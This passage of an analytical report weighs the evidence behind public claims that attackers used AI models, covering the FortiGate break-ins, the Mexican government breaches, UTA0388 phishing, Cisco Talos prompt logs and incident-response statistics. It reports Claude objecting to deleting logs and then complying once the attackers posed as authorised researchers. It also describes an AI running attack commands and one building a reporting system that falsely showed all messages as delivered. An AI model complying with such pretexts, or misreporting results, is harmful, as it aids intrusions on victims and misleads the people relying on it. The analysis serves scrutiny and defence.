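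Another check is to compare Anthropic's records with the email address that the attackers used to register their four domains, which ReliaQuest published. If the records contain that address and show an agent registering the domains on the right dates, they would connect Claude directly to the hotel attacks. Outsiders could then believe the claim about automated domain registration without trusting Anthropic's summary of the whole case.

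It is also unclear how well the rebuilding worked. Anthropic does not say how many rebuilds there were, how long they took or how often the new versions escaped detection. It argues that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders write them. Microsoft lists several Defender alerts that look for what the malware does, such as creating a scheduled task, so changing the file would not necessarily avoid them. Microsoft would have to publish how often these alerts caught the rebuilt versions to show whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

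### How independent the accounts are

Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their "collaboration and support" during its investigation but does not explain what either company contributed. This affects some claims more than others.

A match between two companies' records still counts as corroboration even if one company tipped off the other, provided the matching records existed before the tip. Microsoft and Anthropic may well have compared their records privately, but they have not published a match.

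The two companies' statements about AI would have a single source if one company had adopted the other's conclusion. For example, Anthropic might have told Microsoft that the group was using Claude heavily, and Microsoft might then have written that AI supported much of the operation. Microsoft's comments on ChocoShell are the only part of its evidence about AI that clearly came from the malware itself.

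The attribution has a similar problem because either company may have relied on the other. Anthropic refers to public reporting that may include Microsoft's, and Microsoft may have used information from Anthropic to reach its conclusion. Until the companies explain which of them established what, it is safer to treat Microsoft as the main source for the link to Midnight Blizzard, and Anthropic's description of the Russian speaker and his targets as limited additional support.

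The ReliaQuest researchers published first and credit neither company with helping them. Their report and Microsoft's data make a strong case that the hotel attacks happened and used these servers, even for a reader who distrusts Anthropic entirely.

OpenAI's part is the hardest to assess. Microsoft does not say whether the group used OpenAI's models, or whether OpenAI searched its accounts and found nothing. If the group did use OpenAI's models, Anthropic's account would cover only part of the group's work with AI. A search that found nothing would make it more likely that Claude did most of the AI work Microsoft described.

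## Evidence from attackers' servers and tools found by outside researchers

Researchers sometimes find servers that attackers have left open to the internet. These servers may hold the attacker's prompts, the model's replies, attack plans and stolen data. The files can connect an AI company's records with a victim's, and may include evidence that neither the company nor the victim has, such as the attacker's private notes or conversations with another company's model.

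### What the files can show

Coding agents make this evidence easier to find because they keep records on the user's own computer. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's Talos research team, describes a large collection of prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code and Cursor had left on attackers' machines.

One set of logs covers 64 sessions by a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who was testing websites for weaknesses, possibly without permission. The AI ran more than 500 commands. The operator often gave only a goal, and the AI wrote a tool, ran it and dealt with the errors. An outsider could use logs like these to count how often the operator chose the next step. The logs also include the results of attacks, such as one in which the AI tried about 1.9 million passwords and never got in. The operator kept asking how to run the code that the AI had written, which is some evidence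 of uplift.

Other files are useful for different claims:

| Material | What it can help to test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt logs | AI use, the AI's share | Sessions are missing, or the attacker did some of the work elsewhere |
| AI-written plans | AI use | Nobody carried out the plan |
| Standing instructions and permissions | The AI's share | They set out what the agent was allowed to do, not what it did |
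| Stolen data | The intrusion | The attacker bought the data or copied it from an older leak |
| Source code | The tools | Much of the code is public, and other attackers use it |
| The attacker's notes | The actor, the intrusion, uplift | The attacker was boasting or mistaken |

### Dating and authenticating the files

Researchers should first copy the files and record their hashes, so that anyone can check later that the copies haven't changed. Then they need to date the files. A file's own timestamp is weak evidence, because copying can reset it and whoever controls the server can alter it. Dates that the attacker doesn't control are better. Some companies scan the whole internet and record what each server was running on a given day. A prompt that mentions a particular model is unlikely to be older than that model. If a command in the attacker's log also appears in a victim's log, researchers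 can take the time from the victim's log.

Researchers check whether the files are genuine by comparing them with outside sources. The victim can say whether a stolen document is real and whether it was ever public. The AI company can search its conversations for a sentence from a prompt. Sometimes public records are enough. One operator in the Cisco Talos collection persuaded an AI to help with a mass mailing by claiming that the recipients were former users of his website. The researchers checked the domain's registration and found forum posts from 2009 to 2011 in which people complained that the site had harvested their contacts' addresses. The site was real and apparently his, but many of the recipients had never signed up.

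An attacker, a rival gang or an intelligence agency could plant files to mislead whoever finds the server. Months of logs full of typing errors, routine maintenance and failed attacks would be much harder to fake than a few notes in Russian, especially if some of the entries match records elsewhere. Several people may also have used the server, or somebody else may have broken into it.

Missing files are probably a more common problem than planted ones. Cisco Talos describes a Turkish speaker whose network of hijacked computers had 582 machines mining cryptocurrency at its peak. Payments to the attacker's wallet confirmed that the scheme had worked. A less careful researcher could easily have called the operation AI-built, because the attacker used AI widely on the same servers, but none of the recovered conversations connects AI to the mining tools.

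In the case of a French-speaking thief of passwords and keys, the researchers recovered the AI's standing instructions, a list of 121 types of command it could run without asking, the tools and the output, but no conversations. The instructions mention a source list of 90 million web addresses, and the target list has 9,180 hosts. The output appears to come from 54 targets, and this is the only one of the three figures that is close to a count of victims.

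An AI's false reports of success end up on the attacker's server as well as in the provider's records. The mass mailer's AI built a reporting system that once showed all 2,050 messages sent as delivered. The operator found such figures implausible. Google's statistics showed the mail failing an authentication check every day, and Gmail eventually began to limit it.

Cisco sells security products, and the researchers conclude that AI models' built-in safeguards offered little protection and that companies should use AI agents to defend themselves. Their collection also comes from attackers who made mistakes, so it may not be typical of attackers who remove their traces.

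### The FortiGate break-ins

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by the Amazon security executive CJ Moses, reports that one attacker, or a very small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. FortiGates are firewalls that many organisations also use to let staff connect from outside. The report describes the attacker as Russian-speaking and probably after money. It was published on 20 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026).

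Amazon's researchers found the attacker's server during routine work, and it was open to anyone. It held AI-written attack plans, settings copied from victims' firewalls, and the source code of the attacker's tools. The attacker had broken into victims' systems through exposed sign-in pages and weak passwords.

The attacker's notes record repeated failures, because targets had fixed the flaws or the flaws did not apply to their systems. After one confirmed break-in, the attacker concluded that the victim's most important systems were "well-protected". These setbacks make the collection more believable, since people who plant files to impress someone would be unlikely to include so many.

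The failures are also evidence about how much the AI helped. It wrote technically correct commands, but the attacker could not adapt when a network differed from the plan, and someone with so little skill probably could not have written dozens of tools alone. AWS goes further and says that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, which is plausible but remains a judgement. The AI's plans also included expected success rates, which are forecasts, not results.

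AWS found that the attacker used models from at least two companies, one mainly for programming and planning and the other for help inside particular networks. The attacker once gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more of it. Hardly any other conversation would contain that text, so the company running the model could have searched for it. But AWS does not name either company or cite any provider's records.

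Other researchers did name the models. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes findings by Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers. The attacker's program, ARXON, sent information about a victim's network to Claude and to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and received attack plans during live intrusions. One victim was an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. A blog called Cyber and Ramen published an analysis on 21 February, judging by the link in Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide*. Ampcus Cyber also mentions an earlier phase in December 2025, before Amazon's starting date for the campaign.

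According to Assured (2026), the attacker's logs list more than 2,500 potential targets in over 100 countries. This figure counts the targets the scanning program assessed, so it does not contradict Amazon's figure of 600 break-ins. Amazon does not explain how it arrived at 600, but it could have counted the stolen firewall settings.

AWS and Cyber Security News also differ on the AI's role. AWS describes a person who used AI to plan attacks and write tools. Cyber Security News emphasises that the attacker's tools could process thousands of targets without a person stepping in each time. But the scanning program relied on existing open-source scanners, so its speed is poor evidence that a model was making the decisions.

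Amazon, Hunt.io and Cyber and Ramen seem to have examined the same attacker's files. Their agreement makes it less likely that any of them misread the files, but planted files would have misled all three, so they should count as one source on what the files contain.

Network records are a better second source because they do not come from the attacker's files. VPN Central's *Hackers Use CyberStrikeAI Tool to Hit Fortinet FortiGate Devices* describes traffic records in which one of the two addresses that Amazon published repeatedly contacts FortiGate devices. Tech Jacks Solutions credits Team Cymru, a company that collects such records, with confirming the address. Both websites are secondhand sources, but if they are right, the claim about the attacker's infrastructure has two independent sources. The records do not show whether the attacker got into the devices.

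VPN Central also reports that a program at this address identified itself as CyberStrikeAI, an attack platform that can use Claude and DeepSeek. This gives the claim about AI use a little independent support, though a program's name does not prove that anyone sent a prompt. The other four claims depend on the attacker's files and Amazon's reading of them. Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek appears to have confirmed the case from its own records, and no named victim appears to have confirmed or denied a break-in.

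Amazon has commercial interests here. The article ends by recommending several AWS security products, and Amazon does business through Bedrock with some of the AI companies it might have named.

### The Mexican government breaches

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, announced in late February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude and ChatGPT to steal from Mexican government bodies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) dates the company's blog post to 24 February, while the press report in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* says it appeared on a Wednesday, presumably the 25th. Gambit published its full report on 10 April. According to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* (2026), the company waited so that the affected organisations could deal with the intrusions.

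Gambit worked from logs and other forensic material it had recovered. The hacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and told it to act as an expert hacker. Claude first warned that the requests looked malicious, but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. SC Media adds that Claude objected when asked to delete logs, and that the attackers got around this by posing as authorised security researchers. Refusals like these make the logs slightly more likely to be authentic, since someone making up a story about an obedient AI hacker would have had less reason to include them.

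Gambit's findings reached the public in several versions:

- **Organisations:** ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) gave at least ten on 4 March, including a financial institution. The April figure was nine government organisations. If the financial institution was not a government body, both figures could be right.
- **Dates:** OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, has the thefts ending in January. By April, Gambit put the end of the campaign in mid-February.
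- **Attackers:** Live Science describes a small group, while TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* describes one person.
- **Stolen data:** Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) gives 195 million citizen records and 150 gigabytes. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so a record here can't mean one person. Some people may appear several times, and some records may belong to companies or to people who have died.

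Gambit seems to have found the activity before Anthropic acted on it. According to the press report that Schneier quotes, an Anthropic representative said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. To ban the right accounts, Anthropic must have found them in its own records, which existed before Gambit contacted it. Two independent sources therefore support the claim that the hacker used AI, at least for Claude.

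OpenAI's response is harder to interpret. VPN Central's *Hacker Jailbreaks Claude AI to Generate Exploits and Steal Mexican Government Data* reports only that OpenAI "confirmed ChatGPT blocks such requests". This paraphrase does not make clear whether OpenAI had found the hacker's requests in its records. Gambit's full report refers to GPT-4.1, a model that developers can also use outside ChatGPT. The hacker used it partly to analyse data, and a request to sort a table of names might not have looked harmful enough to block.

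The supposed victims disputed that the break-ins had happened. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the claims, and VPN Central reports a denial from the state of Jalisco. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* lists all three among the affected organisations. Public bodies have a reason to deny losing their citizens' data, and they may not have known about the theft. But Gambit also had a reason to make the case sound large, because it is a security start-up and benefits from worldwide coverage.

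VPN Central found no public leak of the data, so outsiders could not check a sample against real people's details. The agencies' own logs would be the best evidence. Anthropic could also help, because it should have received the output of many of the commands and may be able to tell which systems responded. Its reported statement did not address this. Until somebody publishes such evidence, Gambit's material is the only support for the break-ins and for the claims about how much of the work the AI did and how much difference it made. Nobody has named the hacker.

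### UTA0388 and the ChatGPT accounts

In the third case, researchers started from the attackers' emails and malware. Volexity, which sells incident response and threat intelligence, had noticed phishing emails aimed at several of its customers since June 2025. It announced its findings on 8 October. Callum Roxan, Killian Raimbaud and Steven Adair wrote the report, according to Malpedia, a reference site about malware. They called the group UTA0388 and linked it to China.

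The group invented researchers and institutions and used them to persuade people to open files containing malware called GOVERSHELL. Many of the messages made little sense. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* describes emails that mixed English, Mandarin and German, and malware packages that also contained pornographic videos and Buddhist chants. Volexity considered this typical of automation that takes no account of context. It acknowledged that no single item proved the use of a language model, and had only medium confidence that the group had used "automation, LLM or otherwise", to write and send messages with little human oversight. The sending rate proves very little, because the group sent up to 26 emails in three days, which one person could easily do by hand.

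OpenAI had the account records that Volexity lacked. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with UTA0388. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The 2025 Claude espionage case lacks this kind of match, which ties an account to an attack outside the AI company's own systems. The users had also asked for help with code that resembled GOVERSHELL, including the encrypted web connections that some versions use.

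OpenAI dates its case study to 1 October, but The Hacker News' *From HealthKick to GOVERSHELL* (2025) places OpenAI's disclosure in the same week as Volexity's report. OpenAI's full report links to a Volexity article dated 6 October and titled "APT gone wild". Volexity published two days later under the title "APT Meets GPT". OpenAI had probably seen a draft, or at least been in touch with Volexity, before either company published.

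Even so, each company had its own evidence, so Paubox's *China-linked hackers use ChatGPT to enhance phishing and malware campaigns* is partly right to call OpenAI's report independent confirmation. But it also credits OpenAI with noticing the strange files in the malware packages, an observation that Volexity made and that does not appear in OpenAI's case study.

A third company, the security firm Proofpoint, had seen the group earlier. In July 2025, The Hacker News (2025) covered Proofpoint's report on Chinese groups that had attacked Taiwan's semiconductor industry between March and June. Proofpoint called one of them UNK_DropPitch, and both Volexity and OpenAI found that this group overlapped with UTA0388.

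Volexity and OpenAI provide independent evidence for three claims. Volexity's emails and OpenAI's records both connect the group to the phishing and to similar malware. Both also support the claim that the group used AI, though OpenAI's evidence is much stronger. The two companies also agree on the general attribution. Volexity relied on the choice of targets and on traces of Simplified Chinese in the malware, while OpenAI saw users who wrote in Chinese and took an interest in Taiwanese chip makers and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Neither company named a government agency as the sponsor.

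OpenAI and Volexity disagree more about how closely people supervised the AI. OpenAI saw users asking for small changes to tone and regional wording, which suggests that somebody was reading the drafts. Volexity saw messages that apparently nobody had read before they were sent. Both could be true if the group used ChatGPT for some messages and an automated system for others. The users researched automated phishing with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm that they had gone ahead or which model they would have used. OpenAI lists Chinese, English and Japanese among the languages of the drafts, while Volexity's customers also received messages in French and German.

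There is little evidence of a successful intrusion. Volexity did not have enough data to tell whether UTA0388's use of AI had succeeded, and no named target has confirmed or denied a break-in. OpenAI found that ChatGPT helped the group work faster and improve its language but gave it no new offensive abilities. That finding suits OpenAI because it sells the model, and Volexity, which sells protection from hackers, also benefits from a story about AI-driven spies. On 14 November, when the press was covering Anthropic's espionage report, Volexity reminded its followers of its research on UTA0388.

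In the same October report, OpenAI was more cautious about a similar case. Some Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign, and did not attribute the accounts to North Korea on its own evidence.

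## What incident-response firms' annual reports measure about attackers' use of AI

Incident-response firms might be able to show how common AI use is among attackers in general, because the larger firms investigate hundreds of break-ins a year and compile statistics on them. The files from one attacker's server can't show this. Four reports from 2026 discuss AI: Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026*, which presents Mandiant's cases; CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*; the *Global Incident Response Report 2026* from Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks; and Sophos' *Nowhere, man*.

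| Firm | Period | Evidence | Count of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, Mandiant | January to December 2025 | More than 500,000 hours of investigations | None |
| CrowdStrike | 2025 | Customers' systems, and intelligence on 281 named groups | A percentage rise, without the numbers behind it |
| Unit 42 | October 2024 to September 2025 | More than 750 cases | None |
| Sophos | November 2024 to October 2025 | 661 selected cases | One verified instance |

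### From cases to statistics

A firm's statistics depend first on who its customers are. In the Sophos data, 84 per cent of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees. Unit 42 tends to work for larger organisations with better security, and about 65 per cent of its cases came from organisations headquartered in the United States.

A change in the services a firm sells can also look like a change in crime. Sophos recorded a fourfold rise in attempts at business email compromise, in which criminals misuse a company's email accounts to steal money. It suspects the rise comes from a new service that lets customers hire its investigators by the hour, which made small investigations affordable.

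Each firm then decides which cases to count. The Sophos team recorded its cases in a common format with 52 fields, asked the lead investigator about anything unclear, and dropped cases that stayed unclear or might have identified a customer. Unit 42 emphasised cases that revealed emerging trends. AI is one of those trends, so Unit 42's examples can't show how often attackers use it.

The firms' figures differ even on how attackers get in, which is much easier to observe than AI use. Mandiant found that attackers had exploited a software flaw in 32 per cent of the cases where it could identify the entry route. The figure was 22 per cent for Unit 42 and 16 per cent for Sophos, although Sophos counts root causes instead of entry routes. Some of the gap must come from differences in the firms' customers and categories, which would also affect any count of AI use.

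None of the four firms explains what evidence an investigator needs before labelling a case as AI-enabled. They also can't see much of the evidence they would need. Unit 42 acknowledges that much of the AI activity happens on the attackers' own infrastructure, "beyond our ability to directly observe". Deepfakes aside, Sophos considers it nearly impossible to prove that an attacker used AI to write a phishing email. Missing logs were among the most common problems in Sophos's cases, and some firewalls keep their logs for only seven days, or even 24 hours, by default.

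### One verified case

Sophos found a single "verified and incontrovertible" instance of an attacker using generative AI, a deepfake video sent over social media. The recipient reported it promptly, so it never led to an incident-response investigation. Sophos concluded that enthusiasm about AI attacks far exceeded the evidence.

That is a fair description of the evidence, but a count of one says very little about how many attackers use AI. The number of cases a firm can verify depends on two things it doesn't know:

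Verified cases = all cases × share in which the attacker used AI × chance that this left proof

If a firm verifies AI use in one of 661 cases, attackers may have used AI in almost a third of them or in hardly any. To illustrate with invented figures, if attackers used AI in 30 per cent of the cases but left proof in only 0.5 per cent of those, the firm would expect to verify about one case. It would also expect to verify about one if attackers used AI in 0.5 per cent of the cases and left proof in 30 per cent of those.

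### How much of the AI material in M-Trends comes from break-ins

Most of the general claims about AI in *M-Trends 2026* come from Google Threat Intelligence Group, and only a few come from Mandiant's investigations. Kutscher credits the group with finding that state-sponsored and criminal attackers are using AI to speed up their work, and cites its earlier publications on malware that queries a model while running. The group tracks more campaigns than Mandiant investigates. Mandiant had investigated incidents in 35 of the 83 campaigns that the group began tracking in 2025.

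The full report has one page on AI. On it, Kutscher writes that Mandiant's own investigations found attackers using AI as a theme in their lures, stealing credentials for AI applications and targeting companies that develop AI. An attacker could do all three without using a model. The page's only example of an attacker using AI inside a victim's systems is the credential stealer QUIETVAULT, which Mandiant found while investigating an attack through npm, a public library of software packages. The page does not give the number of cases in which attackers used AI.

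Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving up access, was the second most common entry route at 11 per cent. Kutscher says this method needs a live person to steer the conversation.

This judgement could be true even if attackers use AI widely, because it is more about the victim's weaknesses than the attacker's tools. The FortiGate attacker, for example, planned with AI but got in through weak passwords. An investigator could accurately describe those break-ins as both human failures and AI-assisted attacks.

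### What the 89 per cent counts

CrowdStrike found 89 per cent more "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. This is the best-known figure in the four reports, but CrowdStrike does not define an AI-enabled adversary in the AI chapter or give the number of attacks in either year.

A rise in percentage terms can't tell a reader what share of all attacks these groups carried out. Suppose that there were 10,000 attacks of every kind in 2025, and compare two invented baselines:

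| Baseline | Attacks by groups using AI, 2024 | Attacks by groups using AI, 2025 | Rise | Share of all attacks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 189 | 89% | 1.9% |
| Large | 4,000 | 7,560 | 89% | 75.6% |

Even the large baseline would not show that AI caused the attacks, because the figure counts all attacks by the group, whether or not it used AI in them. For example, a ransomware gang that uses a chatbot only to translate its ransom notes might recruit more members and go from 100 attacks to 189. All 189 would count as attacks by an AI-enabled adversary, even though the extra 89 came from recruitment.

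The number could also rise without any additional attacks. If analysts know in 2024 of 100 groups that use AI and attack ten times a year each, and discover by 2025 that another 89 equally active groups use it too, the count goes from 1,000 to 1,890 attacks. CrowdStrike may have avoided this by following the same groups through both years. It says that most groups that adopted AI attacked more often than in 2024, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison.

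A chart in the AI chapter gives four examples of groups whose incidents rose by 16 to 134 per cent. One is Famous Chollima, CrowdStrike's name for a North Korean group that gets jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Its members use AI to create fake personas and to do the programming work they were hired for. Their activity doubled in 2025. If the 89 per cent includes them, some of the increase is in job fraud, which is different from an AI agent breaking into a network.

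To judge whether AI had made a difference, a reader would also need to know how much attacks by groups that don't use it had grown. If those attacks had risen by 80 per cent, the 89 per cent rise among groups that do use AI would be unremarkable.

CrowdStrike (2026) reworded the finding as "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" in the headline of its press release. That wording suggests that AI played a part in each attack, which is a stronger claim than the one in the report.

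### The 90 organisations

The same press release announced that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. According to the full report, these were victims of one attack. In August 2025 an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, to npm. The code used AI command-line tools that victims had already installed, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code.

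CrowdStrike's count of 90 organisations is good evidence that the malicious code spread widely. It is weaker evidence of what AI did at each organisation, because CrowdStrike does not say how many machines had a suitable AI tool or how many times a tool produced working commands. All 90 cases also result from one attacker's decision to use AI.

Mandiant's QUIETVAULT case may well be the same attack, since that malware also arrived through npm and used the victim's own AI tools to search for secrets. If so, both firms' reports have the same incident as their clearest case of attackers using AI.

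The prompts in such an attack would presumably reach Anthropic or Google from the victims' accounts. In the AI company's records, the attacker would look like an ordinary developer searching their own computer, so the incident-response firm would probably understand the attack better than the AI company would.

CrowdStrike has some firsthand evidence of AI use in other cases. It left working credentials in a public code repository as bait, and an intruder used them to try to reach a Claude model in seven cloud regions. This shows that attackers want AI access that someone else pays for, but not how they would use it. CrowdStrike also found that two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, had the same encryption flaws, which it traced to templates from an AI model called WormGPT. Shared flaws are better evidence of a common source than neat code comments are, although one gang could have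 copied the other's code.

### Faster attacks

Several of the firms also cite attackers' speed as evidence of AI's influence. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long criminals take to move from the first machine they compromise to another. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025, and CrowdStrike linked the drop to AI in its press release.

CrowdStrike's average was already falling before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, which is a reason to doubt that AI explains the decline. The average was 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022 and 62 in 2023. The 40 per cent fall in 2025 was the steepest of the series, so AI may have sped up an existing trend. But CrowdStrike does not compare attackers who used AI with attackers who didn't.

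In the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases, attackers started removing data within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. The headline of a launch post, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), includes the phrase "Attacks Now 4x Faster", but the figure covers only that fastest quarter. Unit 42 also mentions an AI-assisted attack that took 25 minutes, but this was its own simulation, so it shows what is possible rather than what criminals did.

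Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports an even larger change in speed that has an ordinary explanation. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand the access to another gang. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the change to closer cooperation, in which the first gang installs the second gang's malware during the break-in instead of selling the access later. An ordinary script can do this in seconds.

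Mandiant found that the median time attackers spent in a network before anyone noticed them rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of spies and North Korean workers who wanted to stay hidden. Whether a firm finds that attacks are getting faster depends on which attackers it measures and when it stops timing them.

### The cases Unit 42 describes

Unit 42 concluded that attackers had moved "from experimentation to routine operational use" of AI in 2025. It supported this with four short case descriptions, which vary in the quality of their evidence.

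In a ransomware case, investigators recovered scripts with thorough comments and several near-identical versions. In an extortion case, the criminals' replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar and timing. Unit 42 is rightly cautious, describing the scripts as consistent with AI assistance and the messages as consistent with either AI or templates.

The third case involved a thief who had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for demanding money. According to Unit 42, the thief had an AI write one, then recorded a video threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the text from a screen. The AI made the demand more coherent, but the data had already been stolen, so the AI helped with the extortion and not the intrusion.

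The best evidence comes from a case in which an employee used a company's own AI assistant to attack the company. Unit 42's forensic analysis showed that the employee had asked the assistant about internal systems, had it write a program to knock a service offline, and used it to fix errors. Investigators would normally have to ask an AI provider for such evidence. Unit 42 thought the employee probably could not have attacked those systems as effectively without the assistant.

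### Updates from the middle of 2026

None of the four reports covers attacks after 2025. In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said in its Threat Hunting Report that AI was "now embedded across modern adversary operations". That report covers the twelve months to 30 June 2026, so it shares six months with the February report.

CrowdStrike also changed what it counts. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that earlier editions covered only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while the new one includes automated attacks. The change makes sense if agents are starting to do the work that people used to do, but a higher total than last year's could come partly from the new counting method.

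On the report's web page, CrowdStrike (2026) highlights that AI agents triggered detection leads at 2.5 times the rate of humans. A lead is a signal that may deserve an analyst's attention, and very few turn out to be attacks. According to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*, the company identifies more than 14 million leads a day but sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or one for roughly every 140,000 leads. Some of the leads may come from agents doing legitimate work, because an employee's coding agent can search files and run commands much as an intruder would. The figure therefore doesn't show that there were 2.5 AI attacks for every human one.

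In August, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) also listed an 89 per cent surge in "AI-enabled cyber threats" among the findings of the Threat Hunting Report. This is probably the February figure again, because a different period and counting method would be very unlikely to produce the same number.

In a separate report on AI, Sophos (2026) was less dismissive than in its review of 2025 cases. It called 2026 "the inflection point" and described AI-assisted social engineering as operational rather than experimental. It still found that AI was mainly speeding up familiar attacks and that evidence of entirely new types of attack was "limited rather than absent".

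### Comparison with the AI companies' reports

The incident-response firms and the AI companies agree that attackers mostly use AI to do familiar things faster. CrowdStrike found that AI was improving established techniques rather than creating new ones. It judged that LAMEHUG, a Russian group's malware that gets commands from a model, worked no better than ordinary malware. Graham of Anthropic told Congress that the 2025 espionage campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques.

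Some methods in Anthropic's most dramatic cases also appear in the responders' reports without mention of AI. In 2025, according to Kutscher, a group broke into a software provider, stole its customers' sign-in tokens, and used them to search the customers' code for more credentials. Anthropic described a similar method in its 2026 ShinyHunters case and credited AI agents with nearly all of the work. Attackers evidently didn't need agents for the method to work, although the agents may have let fewer people do it faster.

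The reports differ most on autonomy. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had executed or orchestrated most of the operations it described. CrowdStrike knew of attacks that used Claude Code with minimal human oversight, but thought that attackers had not adopted such methods at scale. CrowdStrike doesn't make clear whether it saw those attacks itself or relied on Anthropic's account. Sophos thought fully autonomous attacks were still to come. Microsoft had not seen attackers use agents at scale either, so the disagreement is not simply between AI companies and responders.

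The reports probably differ partly because attackers' use of AI changed between the periods they cover. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026. That period overlaps with the data in *M-Trends 2026* by one month and doesn't overlap with the Unit 42 or Sophos data. Mandiant's own case of an attacker deploying a group of AI agents dates from the second quarter of 2026. Annual reports whose data ends in 2025 can't be used to check claims about attacks in 2026.

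More of the difference comes from how the cases were selected. Anthropic chose its cases because they were remarkable, while Sophos tried to describe its ordinary caseload. Both accounts could be right if only a small number of attackers run AI agents.

Differences in what AI companies and incident responders can observe may explain almost all of the gap between their accounts of how common AI use is among attackers. Everyone in an AI company's misuse records has used AI, so those records can't show what share of attackers do. Responders see attackers of every kind but seldom see whether they used AI. Most of the banned users Anthropic's researchers studied had used the model to develop malware or other attack capabilities, which happens before an attacker reaches a victim.

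Reports that borrow from one another can't settle the question either. Verizon's 2026 report, for instance, uses Anthropic's data in its AI section.

All four firms sell defences, and their conclusions tend to suit their products. CrowdStrike argues that companies need a single security platform that works at machine speed, which it sells. Sophos concludes that ordinary prevention and constant monitoring still work, and it sells both, although it looks more disinterested because it plays down AI. Mandiant's owner, Google, has a further interest because it runs an AI model that attackers misuse. These interests are more reason to distrust the firms' headlines than to distrust their case evidence. CrowdStrike's press release made the 89 per cent sound like a count of AI attacks, but the details in its full report show that it isn't.

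## What national cyber agencies confirm

National cyber agencies don't sell security products, and some have intelligence that no company could collect, so their support for an AI company's claim would be strong evidence. But agencies mostly write about AI in general terms, and a statement that attackers are using AI does not confirm any particular break-in.

### Advisories, assessments and attributions

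The table compares the main kinds of government document about hacking.

| Document | Usual evidence | Who checks it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical advisory on one operation | Emails, malware and logs from victims | The agency's analysts, then anyone who has the samples | The intrusion, the tools, sometimes the use of AI |
| General threat assessment | Intelligence, incident reports, company and academic research | Intelligence analysts who follow common standards | Statements about attackers in general |
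| Formal public attribution | Technical evidence and intelligence, much of it secret | Analysts, then senior officials or ministers | The named actor |

One document can combine several of these. Technical advisories often include a sentence about who was responsible, which is worth weighing separately because the malware described in the advisory may provide no evidence for it.

A formal attribution is partly a political decision. Resilience Media reported that in July 2025 the UK formally linked malware called Authentic Antics to APT28 and sanctioned 18 Russians. APT28 is the Russian group that the press also connected with the 2026 hotel Wi-Fi attacks. A government that accuses another state risks retaliation, and embarrassment if it is wrong, so it has good reason to check its evidence carefully. The public has to take most of that evidence on trust. An attribution also doesn't have to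 mention AI. If a government blamed China for the 2025 Claude espionage campaign, this would support Anthropic's attribution but not its estimate of Claude's share of the work.

Intelligence analysts also use some everyday words in a technical sense. "Likely" and "unlikely" express probabilities, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a government yardstick that puts "unlikely" at roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "likely" at 55 to 75, "highly likely" at 80 to 90 and "almost certain" at 95 or more. "Moderate confidence" describes how good the evidence for a judgement is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90 per cent forecast that depends on a single informant.

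### LAMEHUG, malware that asked a model for commands

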